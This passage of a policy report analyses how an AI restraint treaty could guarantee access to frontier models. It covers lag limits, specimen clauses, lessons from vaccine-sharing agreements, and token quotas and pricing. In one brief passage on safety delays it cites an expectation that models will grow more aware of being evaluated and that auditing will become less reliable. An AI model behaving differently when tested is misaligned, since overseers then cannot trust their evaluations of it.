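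Perplexity would be useful in the disclosure duty, where inspectors could treat a sharp fall in an internal model's loss as a warning that a stronger product was coming. It shouldn't define the lag. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years in which its models improved enormously. If the treaty measured the lag by perplexity alone, a party that still had GPT-4 at the end of that period would have had almost no grounds for complaint.

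### The gap that anyone can download

In the newest measurement, dated 3 December 2026, Raschka puts the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a Mozilla estimate of four months. The two studies used different methods, so the figures don't prove that the gap is closing.

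The gap is larger for some skills. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A party that mainly wants help with cyber defence should ask for a separate limit on the lag, measured on that index, because a model with a good overall average could still be weak at cyber tasks.

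A party gains very little if the treaty lets the supplied model lag further behind the frontier than open-weight models do. Suppose the treaty allows a six-month lag. The supplier can then provide a model with a horizon of about 8.5 hours, while the party could download an open-weight model that is three months behind and, if the METR trend applies to it, has a horizon of about 15 hours. The treaty might still save the party the cost of chips and staff, but the party could pay for hosting of an open-weight model without agreeing to any restraint.

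Raschka measured the lag from proprietary models on the market, not from those still inside the companies. If the best internal models are three months ahead of the public ones, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about six months behind the internal ones. A treaty lag of three months would then give the party roughly the best public model if the clause measured from internal models, and roughly the best free download if it measured from public ones. Negotiators therefore have to agree on the reference point before they argue about the number of months.

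### The case for a deliberate lag

Some delay may be worthwhile for safety. Testers need time to find a new model's dangers, and defenders need time to fix software before many more people can use the model to attack it. Anthropic ran Project Glasswing based on this reasoning. Testing may also take longer in future. Pachocki, in a passage Davidmanheim quotes, expects the main current methods of auditing AI behaviour to become less reliable and models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated.

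The open-weight gap limits how long such a delay can be useful. By Barry's figures, an attacker can download a model with a given level of cyber skill about half a year after closed models first reach that level. If a restraining party's cyber agency had to wait eight months, attackers would have better tools than the agency for about two months. Defenders should therefore get access first, through the restricted tiers described earlier, and general users later.

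Larsen and colleagues warn that delays in deployment build up an overhang of capability that exists but that people aren't yet using, so the change arrives all at once when the delay ends. They still favour slowing down, because the benefit of the time gained can outweigh the harm from the later jump. For an access clause, their warning is a reason to prefer a rolling delay to occasional catch-up. A party whose models always trail by three months sees each improvement soon after the last, whereas one that received a new model once a year would face a tenfold jump in horizon each time.

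A safety delay should also apply to general users in the supplier state. If a model is too dangerous for a hospital in Nairobi in March, it is hard to see why a hospital in Chicago should have it then. A longer delay that applies only to foreign users protects a commercial or military lead. The parties may agree to one, but the party that accepts restraint should be compensated for the extra wait.

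### Specimen wording

The numbers in brackets are suggestions, and "Index" means a composite capability index calculated by the treaty's technical body.

1. The reference model is the most capable general-purpose model that any supplier in a supplier state has finished training or put to use, whether or not the supplier has released it.
2. Each supplier state shall ensure that every restraining party can use a vetted model that scores at least as high on the Index as the model that was the reference model [90] days earlier, and no more than [6] points below the current reference model.
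3. The open-weight gap is the number of days by which the best lawfully downloadable model trails the reference model on the Index. If half this gap is shorter than the period in paragraph 2, it shall replace that period from the start of the next quarter, but the period shall not fall below [30] days.
4. The technical body shall recalculate the Index every quarter and replace tests that no longer separate the leading models. It shall test the version that the party's users receive, and allow each model the same computing per task. Its central estimate binds the parties.
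5. Each supplier state shall ensure that its suppliers report every new general-purpose model to the technical body within [14] days of finishing its training or putting it to use, whichever is earlier. The technical body shall publish the gap between the reference model and the model supplied.
6. The technical body may postpone the duty in paragraph 2 once for each model, by up to [60] days, if it describes a specific danger in writing. During that time the supplier state shall also withhold the model from its own general users.

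Paragraphs 2 and 3 update without a vote, so a supplier state can't block a change by refusing to negotiate. At the current pace, a 90-day lag amounts to about four points, so the six-point limit has no effect. If progress were twice as fast, six points would amount to about 66 days, and the party would be entitled to a better model sooner. If suppliers released their best models immediately, the open-weight gap would be Raschka's 93 days, and paragraph 3 would cut the permitted lag to about 46 days.

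The 30-day minimum leaves time for vetting. Suppliers may want a longer minimum, but the argument for more time weakens once anyone can download a comparable model within a few weeks.

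## Learning from guaranteed shares and lower prices in medicine and vaccine agreements

Health agreements already contain several of the terms that the AI drafts leave out. Two agreements reserve a percentage of a company's output for countries that might otherwise get none, and others set the prices that poorer buyers pay.

The first of these agreements, the World Health Organization's (WHO) Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, grew out of a dispute over virus samples. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to laboratories coordinated by WHO. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and it doubted that Indonesians could afford the vaccine. Flu viruses keep changing, so vaccine makers need fresh samples, and Indonesia's refusal put everyone's preparations at risk. WHO's member states settled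 the dispute in May 2011 by adopting the framework. Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, calls it the first and only working global system for access and benefit-sharing in public health.

### The flu framework and its standard contract

Countries send flu viruses with pandemic potential to WHO's network of laboratories. A company or institute outside the network that receives a sample must sign a contract with WHO called the Standard Material Transfer Agreement 2 (SMTA2). According to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*, each shipment carries a notice of this requirement, and a public online register records where the samples go.

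The model contract that WHO annexed to the Framework lets a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs choose at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it produces it;
- reserve at least 10 percent of that vaccine for WHO at affordable prices;
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine;
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices;
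- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms, including affordable royalties;
- license the technology free of royalties, either to those manufacturers or to WHO, which can pass the licence on.

Makers of other products, such as test kits, choose one commitment from a similar menu. Universities and research institutes only have to consider contributing.

A menu of commitments lets very different companies sign the same contract, but it makes it harder to predict what they will provide. A vaccine maker could choose the two licences and supply no vaccine at all. A footnote to both "at least 10%" figures lets WHO negotiate anything from 5 to 20 percent, so a company could commit only 5 percent. The model contract also doesn't define "affordable".

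The contract requires the company to hand over a percentage of its vaccine production in "real time", and this timing helps the recipients more than the percentage itself. A factory that makes 40 million doses a month and owes 10 percent must hand over 4 million in the first month. If it owed a fixed total by the end of the year, it could supply its richest customers for eleven months and still meet its obligation. WHO also sets the timetable, after consulting an advisory group and coordinating with the company.

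Elsewhere the Framework uses much weaker verbs. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022) excerpts the provision on vaccines made before a pandemic starts. It says that member states "should urge" manufacturers to set aside part of each production cycle, so a government can comply by writing them a letter.

WHO has signed SMTA2s with 15 makers of vaccines and antivirals, including five multinationals and the largest manufacturer in the developing world. Two large diagnostics companies and 76 research institutions have also signed, and 29 of the institutions voluntarily offered a contribution. These figures are undated. WHO's more recent *15 years of PIP implementation* counts more than 100 contracts, which together secure about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production and 250,000 diagnostic kits.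 Since 11 percent is close to the standard rate, most of the big producers have probably signed.

Member states took longer to close a loophole that let a company avoid the contract by having somebody else handle the virus on its behalf. In May 2019, eight years after adopting the Framework, they amended a footnote so that some indirect users must sign too. A second gap remains, because the contract covers physical samples but a modern laboratory can often work from a virus's published genetic sequence instead. The ban on distillation proposed earlier uses the words "however obtained" to prevent this kind of evasion.

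The model contract leaves the parties to agree on duration, termination, liability and force majeure (which excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent performance). Disputes go to binding arbitration, also on conditions that both sides accept. A drafter of an AI clause should be wary of leaving the same terms open, because a state needs to know them when its supplier stops delivering.

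Only WHO and the company sign an SMTA2, so the contract doesn't bind the government of the country where the factory is. During the 2009 flu pandemic, Australia had its vaccine maker CSL fill domestic orders before exporting to the United States. An SMTA2 would have given WHO a claim against CSL but none against Australia. No flu pandemic has happened since 2011, so nobody knows how many of the promised doses would cross a border.

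Rich governments also have claims on the same factories. *GSK to supply Europe with 85mn pandemic flu vaccines* (Balfour, 2022) reports that the European Commission's health emergency authority reserved 85 million doses of GSK's pandemic flu vaccine in 2022. If GSK could not fill every order at once, who got doses first would depend on which contract had priority, and the model SMTA2 has no rule on this. A supplier should therefore set aside any guaranteed share before it calculates how much it has left to sell.

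### Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement

The Framework covers only influenza, so it gave countries no claim to COVID-19 vaccines. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, would extend the exchange to other pathogens with pandemic potential. Article 12 sets up the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. Countries would share samples and genetic sequences, and manufacturers would share the resulting vaccines, treatments and tests.

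The agreement's main promise is in Article 12.6 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer must give WHO "rapid access targeting 20% of their real time production" under a legally binding contract. The manufacturer must donate at least 10 percent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 percent for WHO at affordable prices, "with flexibility based on the nature and capacity" of the company.

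Only the 10 percent donation is firm. A company that made 100 million doses would have to donate 10 million. If it then reserved 2 million more at a discount, it could argue that it had aimed for 20 percent and that its capacity allowed no more. These terms are still stronger than those in an early draft. Knowledge Ecology International (2023) pointed out that the draft made the 20 percent one of several options, as in the flu contract. The *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) reports that a fixed commitment from every participating manufacturer was a key request of developing countries.

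The article leaves some large questions to an annex. A footnote postpones the definition of "participating manufacturer", so it isn't yet clear whether a company could avoid the duty by not taking part. For a public health emergency that falls short of a pandemic, the annex need only include "options" for access.

WHO would distribute the products according to health risk and need. A country that sent the crucial sample would have no better claim than one that sent nothing. That is sensible in a pandemic, but an access clause has to work differently, because a state that gives up a laboratory will want benefits that states giving up nothing don't receive.

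Two timing rules are worth copying. All elements of the system "shall come into operation simultaneously", and the agreement opens for signature only after the Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopts the annex. Companies therefore can't collect samples under the new system while the benefits are still under discussion. But the whole agreement has to wait until the annex is finished, and it then needs 60 ratifications.

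### Where the talks on the annex stand

Nobody can sign the Pandemic Agreement yet. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for its PABS annex, and on 22 May the Assembly gave them another year (Buder, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026). The ninth round ended on 13 November without a deal. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) quotes the Brazilian co-chair as reporting considerable progress on both access and benefits, and lists further rounds for January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms that the new target is the May 2027 Assembly.

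The hardest dispute is about contracts. In December 2025 more than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts that would bind every user of a pathogen to enforceable duties from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that such duties could slow early research, burden small companies and drive users to get their samples elsewhere. They would prefer that the annex set minimum terms and that WHO negotiate with each manufacturer. Developing countries have not changed their position much. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that almost every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September round called for contracts.

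Two models were under discussion from July. Under the Africa Group's model, countries or regions would keep the samples and data, and manufacturers would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract before using them. The EU's model would link existing laboratories and databases under common rules and offer several routes to access. Both would give each sample a permanent identifier so that others could trace it.

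*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that negotiators were still discussing even the scope of PABS, including what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", whether to attach a list, and whether to exclude influenza. Drafters of an AI treaty should expect similar trouble defining "frontier model".

In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) doubts that the basic exchange gives sample providers much leverage. Several countries may hold the same pathogen, and a company that gets it from one of them does not need to bargain with the others. It may also be impractical to prove afterwards which sample led to which vaccine. Love would instead impose the duty to share when a manufacturer seeks approval to sell its product, because governments control that step.

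Pakistan's delegation answered a version of this argument at a meeting in November. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes its reply, "Availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access". The reply has some force, because a company that plans to sell a vaccine worldwide wants clear legal title to its materials. But the company might not want that enough to give away a tenth of its output.

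### COVAX: what happened when everyone wanted the same doses

Gavi, WHO and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations set up COVAX in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines for countries at every income level. Richer members paid for their own doses, and donors paid for the doses of 92 poorer members. COVAX aimed to provide 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for about a fifth of each member's population.

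| Date | Planned deliveries | Actual deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2021 | At least 170 million doses | 65 million |
| End of 2021 | 2 billion, cut in September to about 1.4 billion | Just under 1 billion |
| End of 2023, when COVAX closed | The original 2 billion, two years late | Almost 2 billion, to 146 economies |

Rich states had ordered first. By mid-November 2020, governments had reserved 7.48 billion vaccine doses from 13 manufacturers, according to a count by Anthony So and Joshua Woo in the *BMJ*. High-income countries, with 14 percent of the world's people, held 51 percent of those doses. COVAX was still raising money, and by the end of that year it had about $2.4 billion for its poorer members.

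COVAX also depended heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, which was to make most of the early doses for poorer members. In late March 2021, as infections surged in India, the government held back vaccine exports. By May, COVAX's partners expected to be 190 million doses short at the end of June. The institute did not resume shipments to COVAX until late November.

Better wording would not have fixed most of this, because doses were too scarce in the first half of 2021, COVAX lacked the cash to order early, and some of the vaccines it counted on arrived late. For example, European Pharmaceutical Review's *200 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine to be made available for COVAX* reported a "statement of intent" from Sanofi and GSK, subject to regulatory approval. European regulators did not approve that vaccine until November 2022, when COVAX already had more doses than countries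 wanted.

The wording of agreements affected who bore the shortage. A statement of intent gives the buyer no claim if the product works and the seller prefers another customer. COVAX's contracts with companies could not oblige India to allow exports of the doses, and they did not put COVAX ahead of governments that had ordered earlier. Many donated doses came at short notice and close to their expiry dates, because donors had promised a number of doses without promising that they would be usable. The Pandemic Agreement now calls for donations with adequate shelf life and predictable deliveries, but parties need only "endeavour" to provide them.

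A firm contract also cannot guarantee that supplies arrive on time. Gavi paid Novavax about $700 million in advance for vaccine that ran late, and each side blamed the other for the failed order. In a 2024 settlement, Novavax agreed to provide up to $475 million in cash and vaccine credits. This recovered much of the money but came too late for people who had needed a vaccine in 2021.

### Who pays what for the same medicine

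Drugs are expensive to develop, but each extra dose is usually cheap to make. A company can therefore profit from selling at a low price to people who would never pay the full one, as long as the cheap doses don't reach its richer customers. This is called differential pricing, and the price differences can be very large.

| Product | Lower-income or middle-income buyer | Richer buyer |
|---|---|---|
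| HPV vaccine, per dose, 2013 | $4.50 through Gavi | More than $100 |
| Lenacapavir for HIV prevention, per year | About $40 for generic versions, planned from 2027 | $28,218, the US list price in 2025 |
| AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, per dose, early 2021 | $5.25 in South Africa | About $2.16 in the EU |

In the last row, South Africa paid more than richer countries did. South African officials said they were told this was because richer countries had invested in the vaccine's development. Whatever the merits of that explanation, a middle-income state that bargains alone and late can pay more than a rich one.

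HIV drug prices fell mostly because generic makers competed with each other, and only partly because patent holders gave discounts. A year of combination treatment cost more than $10,000 around 2000. The Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350 in 2001, and by 2023 the Global Fund, which finances treatment in poorer countries, was paying less than $45 for a better combination. For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably competition from open-weight models, which limits what a supplier can charge for tasks those models do well.

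The Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed body, creates such competition by agreement. It negotiates a licence with the patent holder and passes it on to generic manufacturers, which may sell in a set list of countries. In its mRNA programme, it has worked with 93 manufacturers, developers and partners across 24 countries (Medicines Patent Pool, 2026).

Access to low-priced lenacapavir, an injection that people take twice a year, depends on which countries the maker's licences cover. In October 2024 the maker, Gilead, licensed six generic companies directly, without royalties, to supply 120 mostly poorer countries. The licences left out Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Peru, although all four had hosted trials of the drug. In September 2025 funders and generic makers announced a price of about $40 a year, but the excluded countries have to negotiate with Gilead separately.

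Gilead itself chose which countries its licences cover. Gavi's board sets an income limit for support, recently about $1,800 per person a year, and UNICEF runs the purchasing. Middle-income countries tend to lose out under either method because companies see them as paying markets and donors concentrate on the poorest. Average income is also a poor guide to what a health ministry can afford or how many poor people it serves.

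A country just above the line has some options. In 2020 the Medicines Patent Pool and ViiV, the maker of the HIV drug dolutegravir, agreed a separate licence for Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Malaysia, which their earlier licence had excluded. Colombia was more confrontational. In 2024 it issued a compulsory licence, which allows generic supply without the patent holder's consent. An AI treaty could avoid some of these disputes by raising a party's price gradually as its income rises. It should also specify how prices are set, since a supplier that sets the tiers alone can move a country to a different tier whenever it likes.

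Companies use labelling and legal restrictions to prevent the resale of low-price medicines in richer countries. After traders diverted cheap HIV drugs from Africa to Europe in the early 2000s, GSK coloured its tablets for poorer countries red. A 2003 EU regulation bans imports of registered low-price medicines, and manufacturers can register a product if they sell it at no more than a quarter of the average price in rich countries, or at production cost plus 15 percent. Licences also limit where a generic company may sell.

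### What carries over to AI

Resale is easier to control for AI queries than for medicines in one respect, because a customer can't stockpile unused queries and ship them to a richer country as it could with doses. A customer can still resell its account, so suppliers need to check who is using the service, but they don't need physical markers such as coloured tablets.

API access cannot be stockpiled, so a ministry that relies on it loses the service as soon as supply stops. By contrast, a country with three months of vaccine in store has three months to find another source. Late delivery is also a poor remedy, because a tax office that needed a million queries in March gains little from receiving them in December. The closest thing to a stockpile is the local copy of a weaker model suggested earlier.

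Copying a model costs almost nothing, whereas a vaccine maker may need months to open another production line. The computing capacity that runs the model is what is scarce. For AI, a share of "real time production" would therefore mean a share of computing capacity as it becomes available, and the number of licences or user accounts would be a poor measure. Suppliers can move chips between customers within minutes, so they can provide a guaranteed share quickly but can also withdraw it just as quickly when a richer customer wants the capacity.

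Suppliers can readily sign the health clauses because they have to meet them only in an emergency that may never come. Fifteen manufacturers accepted the flu contract on those terms, and none has yet had to deliver pandemic vaccine under it. Suppliers would have to meet an AI access clause continuously from the first day, so they will bargain harder over each percentage point.

The largest difference is what states give. A pathogen sample is useful to the company that receives it, and the country can't take it back. Restraint is ongoing, so a state can withdraw it if the supplier stops meeting its obligations. Restraint is also harder to replace. If one country refuses to share a virus, another may have the same strain, but one state's promise not to train a frontier model doesn't stop its neighbour from training one.

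AI companies, however, don't need anyone's restraint to build or sell their products. WHO can withhold virus samples from a vaccine maker that won't sign a contract, but an AI treaty body has nothing similar to withhold. Love's suggestion fits this case better than it fits vaccines. A supplier state could make the duty a condition of doing business in its own market: "No supplier shall offer a frontier model for sale in a supplier state unless it has signed the standard access contract." The company would then sign to keep its largest market.

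Restraint also benefits every supplier state, including any that pays nothing towards access, so each would prefer that another provide the computing capacity. The treaty therefore has to name each supplier state and specify its share of the cost. Otherwise, a party that exercises restraint may find that several governments jointly owe it access and none will pay.

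## Setting quantity and price for AI access

A right to buy access to a vetted model at list price sets the price of each request, but it does not oblige the supplier to serve every request. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells API access to most major models. Developers of closed models changed a version's posted price in fewer than one month in twenty. When demand exceeds capacity, they mostly keep the price unchanged and ration use, so a party with a right to the list price still has to wait like other customers.

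In spring 2026, customers had already booked all the computing capacity due to come online before August or September, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Tech Brew (2026) reported that OpenAI dropped its Sora video model partly to free up computing power, and that Anthropic metered use on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time. Those hours are busy for American customers, but they also cover the whole afternoon in Accra. A summary on daily.dev adds that the limits affected about 7 percent of users, mainly heavy subscribers, and did not apply to API customers who paid per token. API customers had separate limits, which Anthropic raised substantially once it gained the use of a cluster with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes.

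By November the market had turned, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. The market will probably swing like this several times during a five-year clause. Suppliers will agree to a quota most readily when they have idle chips, so a restraining party should try to settle the quantity then.

### Four ways to promise a quantity

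A fixed allotment entitles a party to a set number of tokens, the unit in which suppliers meter use, each month. Anyone can check it against the bills. But its share of the supplier's capacity shrinks as the supplier grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, an allotment equal to 10 percent of a supplier's capacity at signature would equal 2.5 percent after one year and about 0.6 percent after two.

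Access set as a share of a supplier's capacity grows as that capacity grows, but the treaty has to define capacity. If it counts only the chips that serve customers, a supplier can shrink the total by moving chips to its own research. The definition should therefore cover all the computing a supplier uses to run general-purpose models, including for its own staff.

A supplier gives up almost nothing by granting a party priority in the queue when chips are idle, and the priority helps the party most when chips are scarce. But it doesn't guarantee any amount of access, and it loses value if the supplier sells the same priority to many others. The treaty would have to specify who waits while the party is served.

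Under a most-favoured-customer rule, a party gets terms at least as good as the supplier gives any comparable buyer. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* shows how much this could save. SpaceX had been renting small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for $15 to $15.50 per chip per hour. In November it cut the price to $10 to $12, roughly what large customers such as Anthropic and Google paid. Small renters had been paying about a quarter to a half more than large ones. The rule would have protected them on price, but it can't create capacity. A supplier can also evade it with secret rebates or by claiming that no other customer is comparable.

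| Rule | In a shortage | As the supplier grows | How a supplier could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed allotment | Amount is safe | Loses value | Serve a cheaper model |
| Share of capacity | Shrinks only if capacity does | Keeps pace | Define capacity narrowly |
| Priority | Party waits least | No guaranteed amount | Sell priority to many others |
| Most-favoured customer | Party waits as long as the best-treated buyer | Follows the market | Hide discounts |

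A share with priority at busy times addresses most of these weaknesses. A small fixed minimum would help if the supplier lost a data centre.

Any quota set in tokens must also name the model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found input prices ranging from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens. At those prices, 100 trillion input tokens would cost between $1 million and $15 billion.

### What a tenth of capacity would buy

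Suppose a supplier can process 1,000 trillion tokens a month and must reserve 10 percent for the parties that accept restraint, which have 2 billion people between them. Those parties would get 100 trillion tokens a month, or 50,000 per person.

The assumed capacity is realistic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* cites Google's claim to process 1.2 billion tokens a second, or more than 3,000 trillion a month. The same essay models an ordinary request as 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, so a person's monthly share of 50,000 tokens would cover five such requests. For agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and reread their material, it uses 26,000 tokens for a shorter request and 129,000 for a long one. The monthly share would cover one shorter request or less than half of a long one. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, more than half of what the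 treaty would give 2 billion people.

However, most people would not use their share directly. If the parties gave the whole quota to 20 million teachers, nurses and officials, each would have 5 million tokens a month, enough for about 190 of the shorter agent requests. A quota of this size could support public services but not replace the consumer market.

The rule for dividing the quota matters as much as the quota's size. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) found no systematic mechanism for spreading AI fairly across the world, so drafters have no established formula to borrow. The table compares three possible formulas using invented parties. "By income" divides the quota in proportion to national income, as a market tends to. "By need" weights each person by the inverse of their party's average income.

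| Party | Tokens per person, by population | By income | By need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1.5 billion people, $2,000 a year each | 50,000 | 29,000 | 60,000 |
| B: 400 million people, $5,000 a year each | 50,000 | 71,000 | 24,000 |
| C: 100 million people, $20,000 a year each | 50,000 | 286,000 | 6,000 |

Party C gets almost 50 times as much under the income rule as under the need rule. It is also the party most likely to be capable of building a frontier model, so allocating access purely by need would give the least to the state whose restraint matters most. Population is a sensible way to set the basic entitlement, and a separate reserve can supply the extra access for parties that close capacity. The treaty can account for poverty by charging poorer parties less.

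Some parties won't be able to use their full share. Dennis and colleagues point to weak broadband, unreliable electricity and a shortage of digital skills in many poorer countries. A party should be able to transfer what it can't use to another restraining party. A party could also use up its share too early. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, according to Fortune (2026), and a health ministry could use up a yearly quota just as fast. Monthly quotas would shorten any period without access.

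### When a task takes ten times as many tokens

Suppose each person gets 50,000 tokens a month, enough for ten typical tasks at today's 5,000 tokens each. If agents come to use 50,000 tokens per task, that fixed allotment would cover only one. A 10 percent share of the supplier's capacity that starts at the same amount would cover more, because it would grow with capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models of a given size grows about 3.4 times a year. If the supplier grew at that rate and the tenfold rise in tokens per task took one year, the share would provide 170,000 tokens per person, enough for 3.4 tasks. The parties would need about 29 percent of capacity to keep all ten tasks.

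They probably shouldn't ask for that. A model that uses ten times the tokens on a task usually does more, such as settling a benefit claim that the older model only summarised. Other customers face the same rise in token use, so a party with a constant share keeps its relative position. Epoch AI's proxies suggest total token demand is growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as capacity, although the essay calls these estimates highly uncertain.

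A better safeguard would tie each party's share to a list of tasks that public agencies in the supplier states actually give to AI. The treaty's technical body would measure how much computing the supplied model needs for these tasks, and would update the list every year. If a party's share covered far fewer of the tasks than it did at signature, the share would rise, up to an agreed limit. Without yearly updates, the computing needed for the list would keep falling and the safeguard would never take effect.

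### Current prices, and why a fixed price goes bad

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's most capable generally available model. The previous version cost $10 and $50. Bien's *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents* gives the list prices of two cheaper models. The last column of the table shows the cost of the 100-trillion-token quota for a year, assuming eight input tokens for every output token and no discounts.

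| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Yearly cost of the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $13.9 billion |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $6.9 billion |
| Amazon Ergo | $1 | $3 | $1.5 billion |

Ergo is cheaper than Opus, but how closely it matches Opus's ability depends on the task. In Amazon's (2026) tests on software tasks from its own businesses, Ergo passed 65.4 percent and Opus 5.5 passed 85.3 percent. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) puts Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus's. Amazon gives Ergo's average cost as $1.41 a task, which implies about $14 for Opus. Each passed task would then cost about $2.20 with Ergo and $16.50 with Opus.

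On Amazon's longest tasks, Ergo passed 20.5 percent and Opus passed 60.1 percent. On an independent test of business workflows, the two scored almost the same. When Bien used both to prepare a podcast page, Opus cost three to five times as much and returned 32 verified links, compared with Ergo's 20. So a tax office with millions of routine letters might choose Ergo, while a team repairing old payment software might save money with Opus. Defining the entitlement as a number of tokens gives every office a reason to pick the most expensive model, whereas defining it as an amount of computing or a sum at list prices lets each office choose the model that suits its work.

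Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given capability falls 71 percent a year after adjusting for quality. At that rate, if a treaty fixed a price of $100 for some amount of work, the market price would be about $29 after a year and $8 after two. Nearly all of the fall comes from new models, while older ones keep their posted prices. Developers typically stop serving a version after 16 months, so a treaty that fixed the price of a named model could soon apply to a model that is no longer sold.

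*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found an even steeper fall. It measured the full cost of running a benchmark, including the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Yet the cost of running frontier models rose by a factor of three to eighteen each year, because the models grew and reasoned at greater length. A party that pays a fixed price per unit of ability will therefore soon pay too much, while a fixed budget for the best model will soon buy too little of it. The clause needs a formula that the technical body uses to recalculate the price every quarter.

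### Four price rules

The market price is the easiest to administer, but a treaty would need to define "list price". Under Anthropic's rate card for its 5.1 models, the term excludes promotional prices, batch jobs that need no immediate answer are half price, and restricting processing to the United States adds 10 percent. Promotional prices can also rise after a party has come to depend on a model. Zhang and colleagues found two heavily used models whose developers raised low launch prices after customers had adopted the models.

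Pricing access at cost plus a margin sounds fairer, but because the parties don't know the supplier's costs, it could charge them for part of its research. It would also have less reason to become more efficient. The clause should exclude training costs and let an auditor inspect the accounts. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a gross margin of about 50 percent on its GPT models, so a cost-based price could be well below list price.

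Under income tiers, poorer parties pay less. Dennis and colleagues calculated in January 2025 that a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription would take at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries, and noted that no leading developer varied its prices by country. Many suppliers may already be selling cheaply to win users, which leaves less room to cut prices further. Customers in rich countries could also disguise their location to get the lower price. That is a serious problem for consumer accounts, but much less of one for a treaty quota that registered public bodies use.

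A free floor gives each party a basic amount of access at no charge and makes it pay for anything more. A poor state can then rely on some access even in a bad budget year, and payment above the floor discourages waste. The floor has to be large enough to run real services, or a poor state will be able to try the models but not afford the access those services need.

The table prices one year's quota for party C, which has 100 million people, using Opus 5.5 and assuming the model costs half its list price to run.

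| Price rule | Yearly bill |
|---|---|
| Market price | $347 million |
| Cost plus 10 percent | $191 million |
| Income tier at a quarter of list price | $87 million |
| First half free, list price above it | $173 million |

A free minimum amount of access, with income-based prices for any use above it, seems the best combination for most treaties. A most-favoured-customer price cap would keep a state party from paying more than a large company that bargained well.

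### Who bears the cost

On the same assumption, supplying the whole quota would cost about $3.5 billion a year. That is about 1 percent of the $325 billion that Zhang and colleagues say the four largest US cloud companies planned to invest in 2025. In a shortage, the real cost would be higher because the supplier would also turn away customers willing to pay more.

If the company bears the cost, the treaty works like a tax on selling frontier models. Governments like this because it needs no budget vote. But a company that loses money on every request has a reason to make its service to the parties slow and inconvenient. It will also pass some of the cost on to its other customers.

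If the supplier state pays, its taxpayers fund a safety benefit that other countries share, and its legislature can cut the funding in any year. Existing programmes are far smaller than the worked example. Dennis and colleagues report that the US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI, an amount that would cover the worked example's costs for less than a day.

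A common budget spreads the cost among all the states that gain from restraint, including rich ones with no frontier developer. It could also pay whichever supplier offered the best terms. But contributors fall behind on their payments, and money alone would not have secured capacity in spring 2026, when other customers had booked it months ahead. The budget should therefore pay for capacity that suppliers are already legally required to reserve.

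### Binding a private supplier

A treaty binds only states, so if an American company refused to serve a state that is party to the treaty, that state might have a claim against the United States but would normally have none against the company. The supplier state has to create the company's duty to serve in its own law or by contract.

A government can write the reserved share into the licence that a company must sign before it sells frontier models there. A regulator could fine companies that broke the contract. A licence is the strongest tool in a shortage, because the company can't avoid the duty by finding a richer customer. Companies may ask the courts for compensation, so the law should specify what they will be paid.

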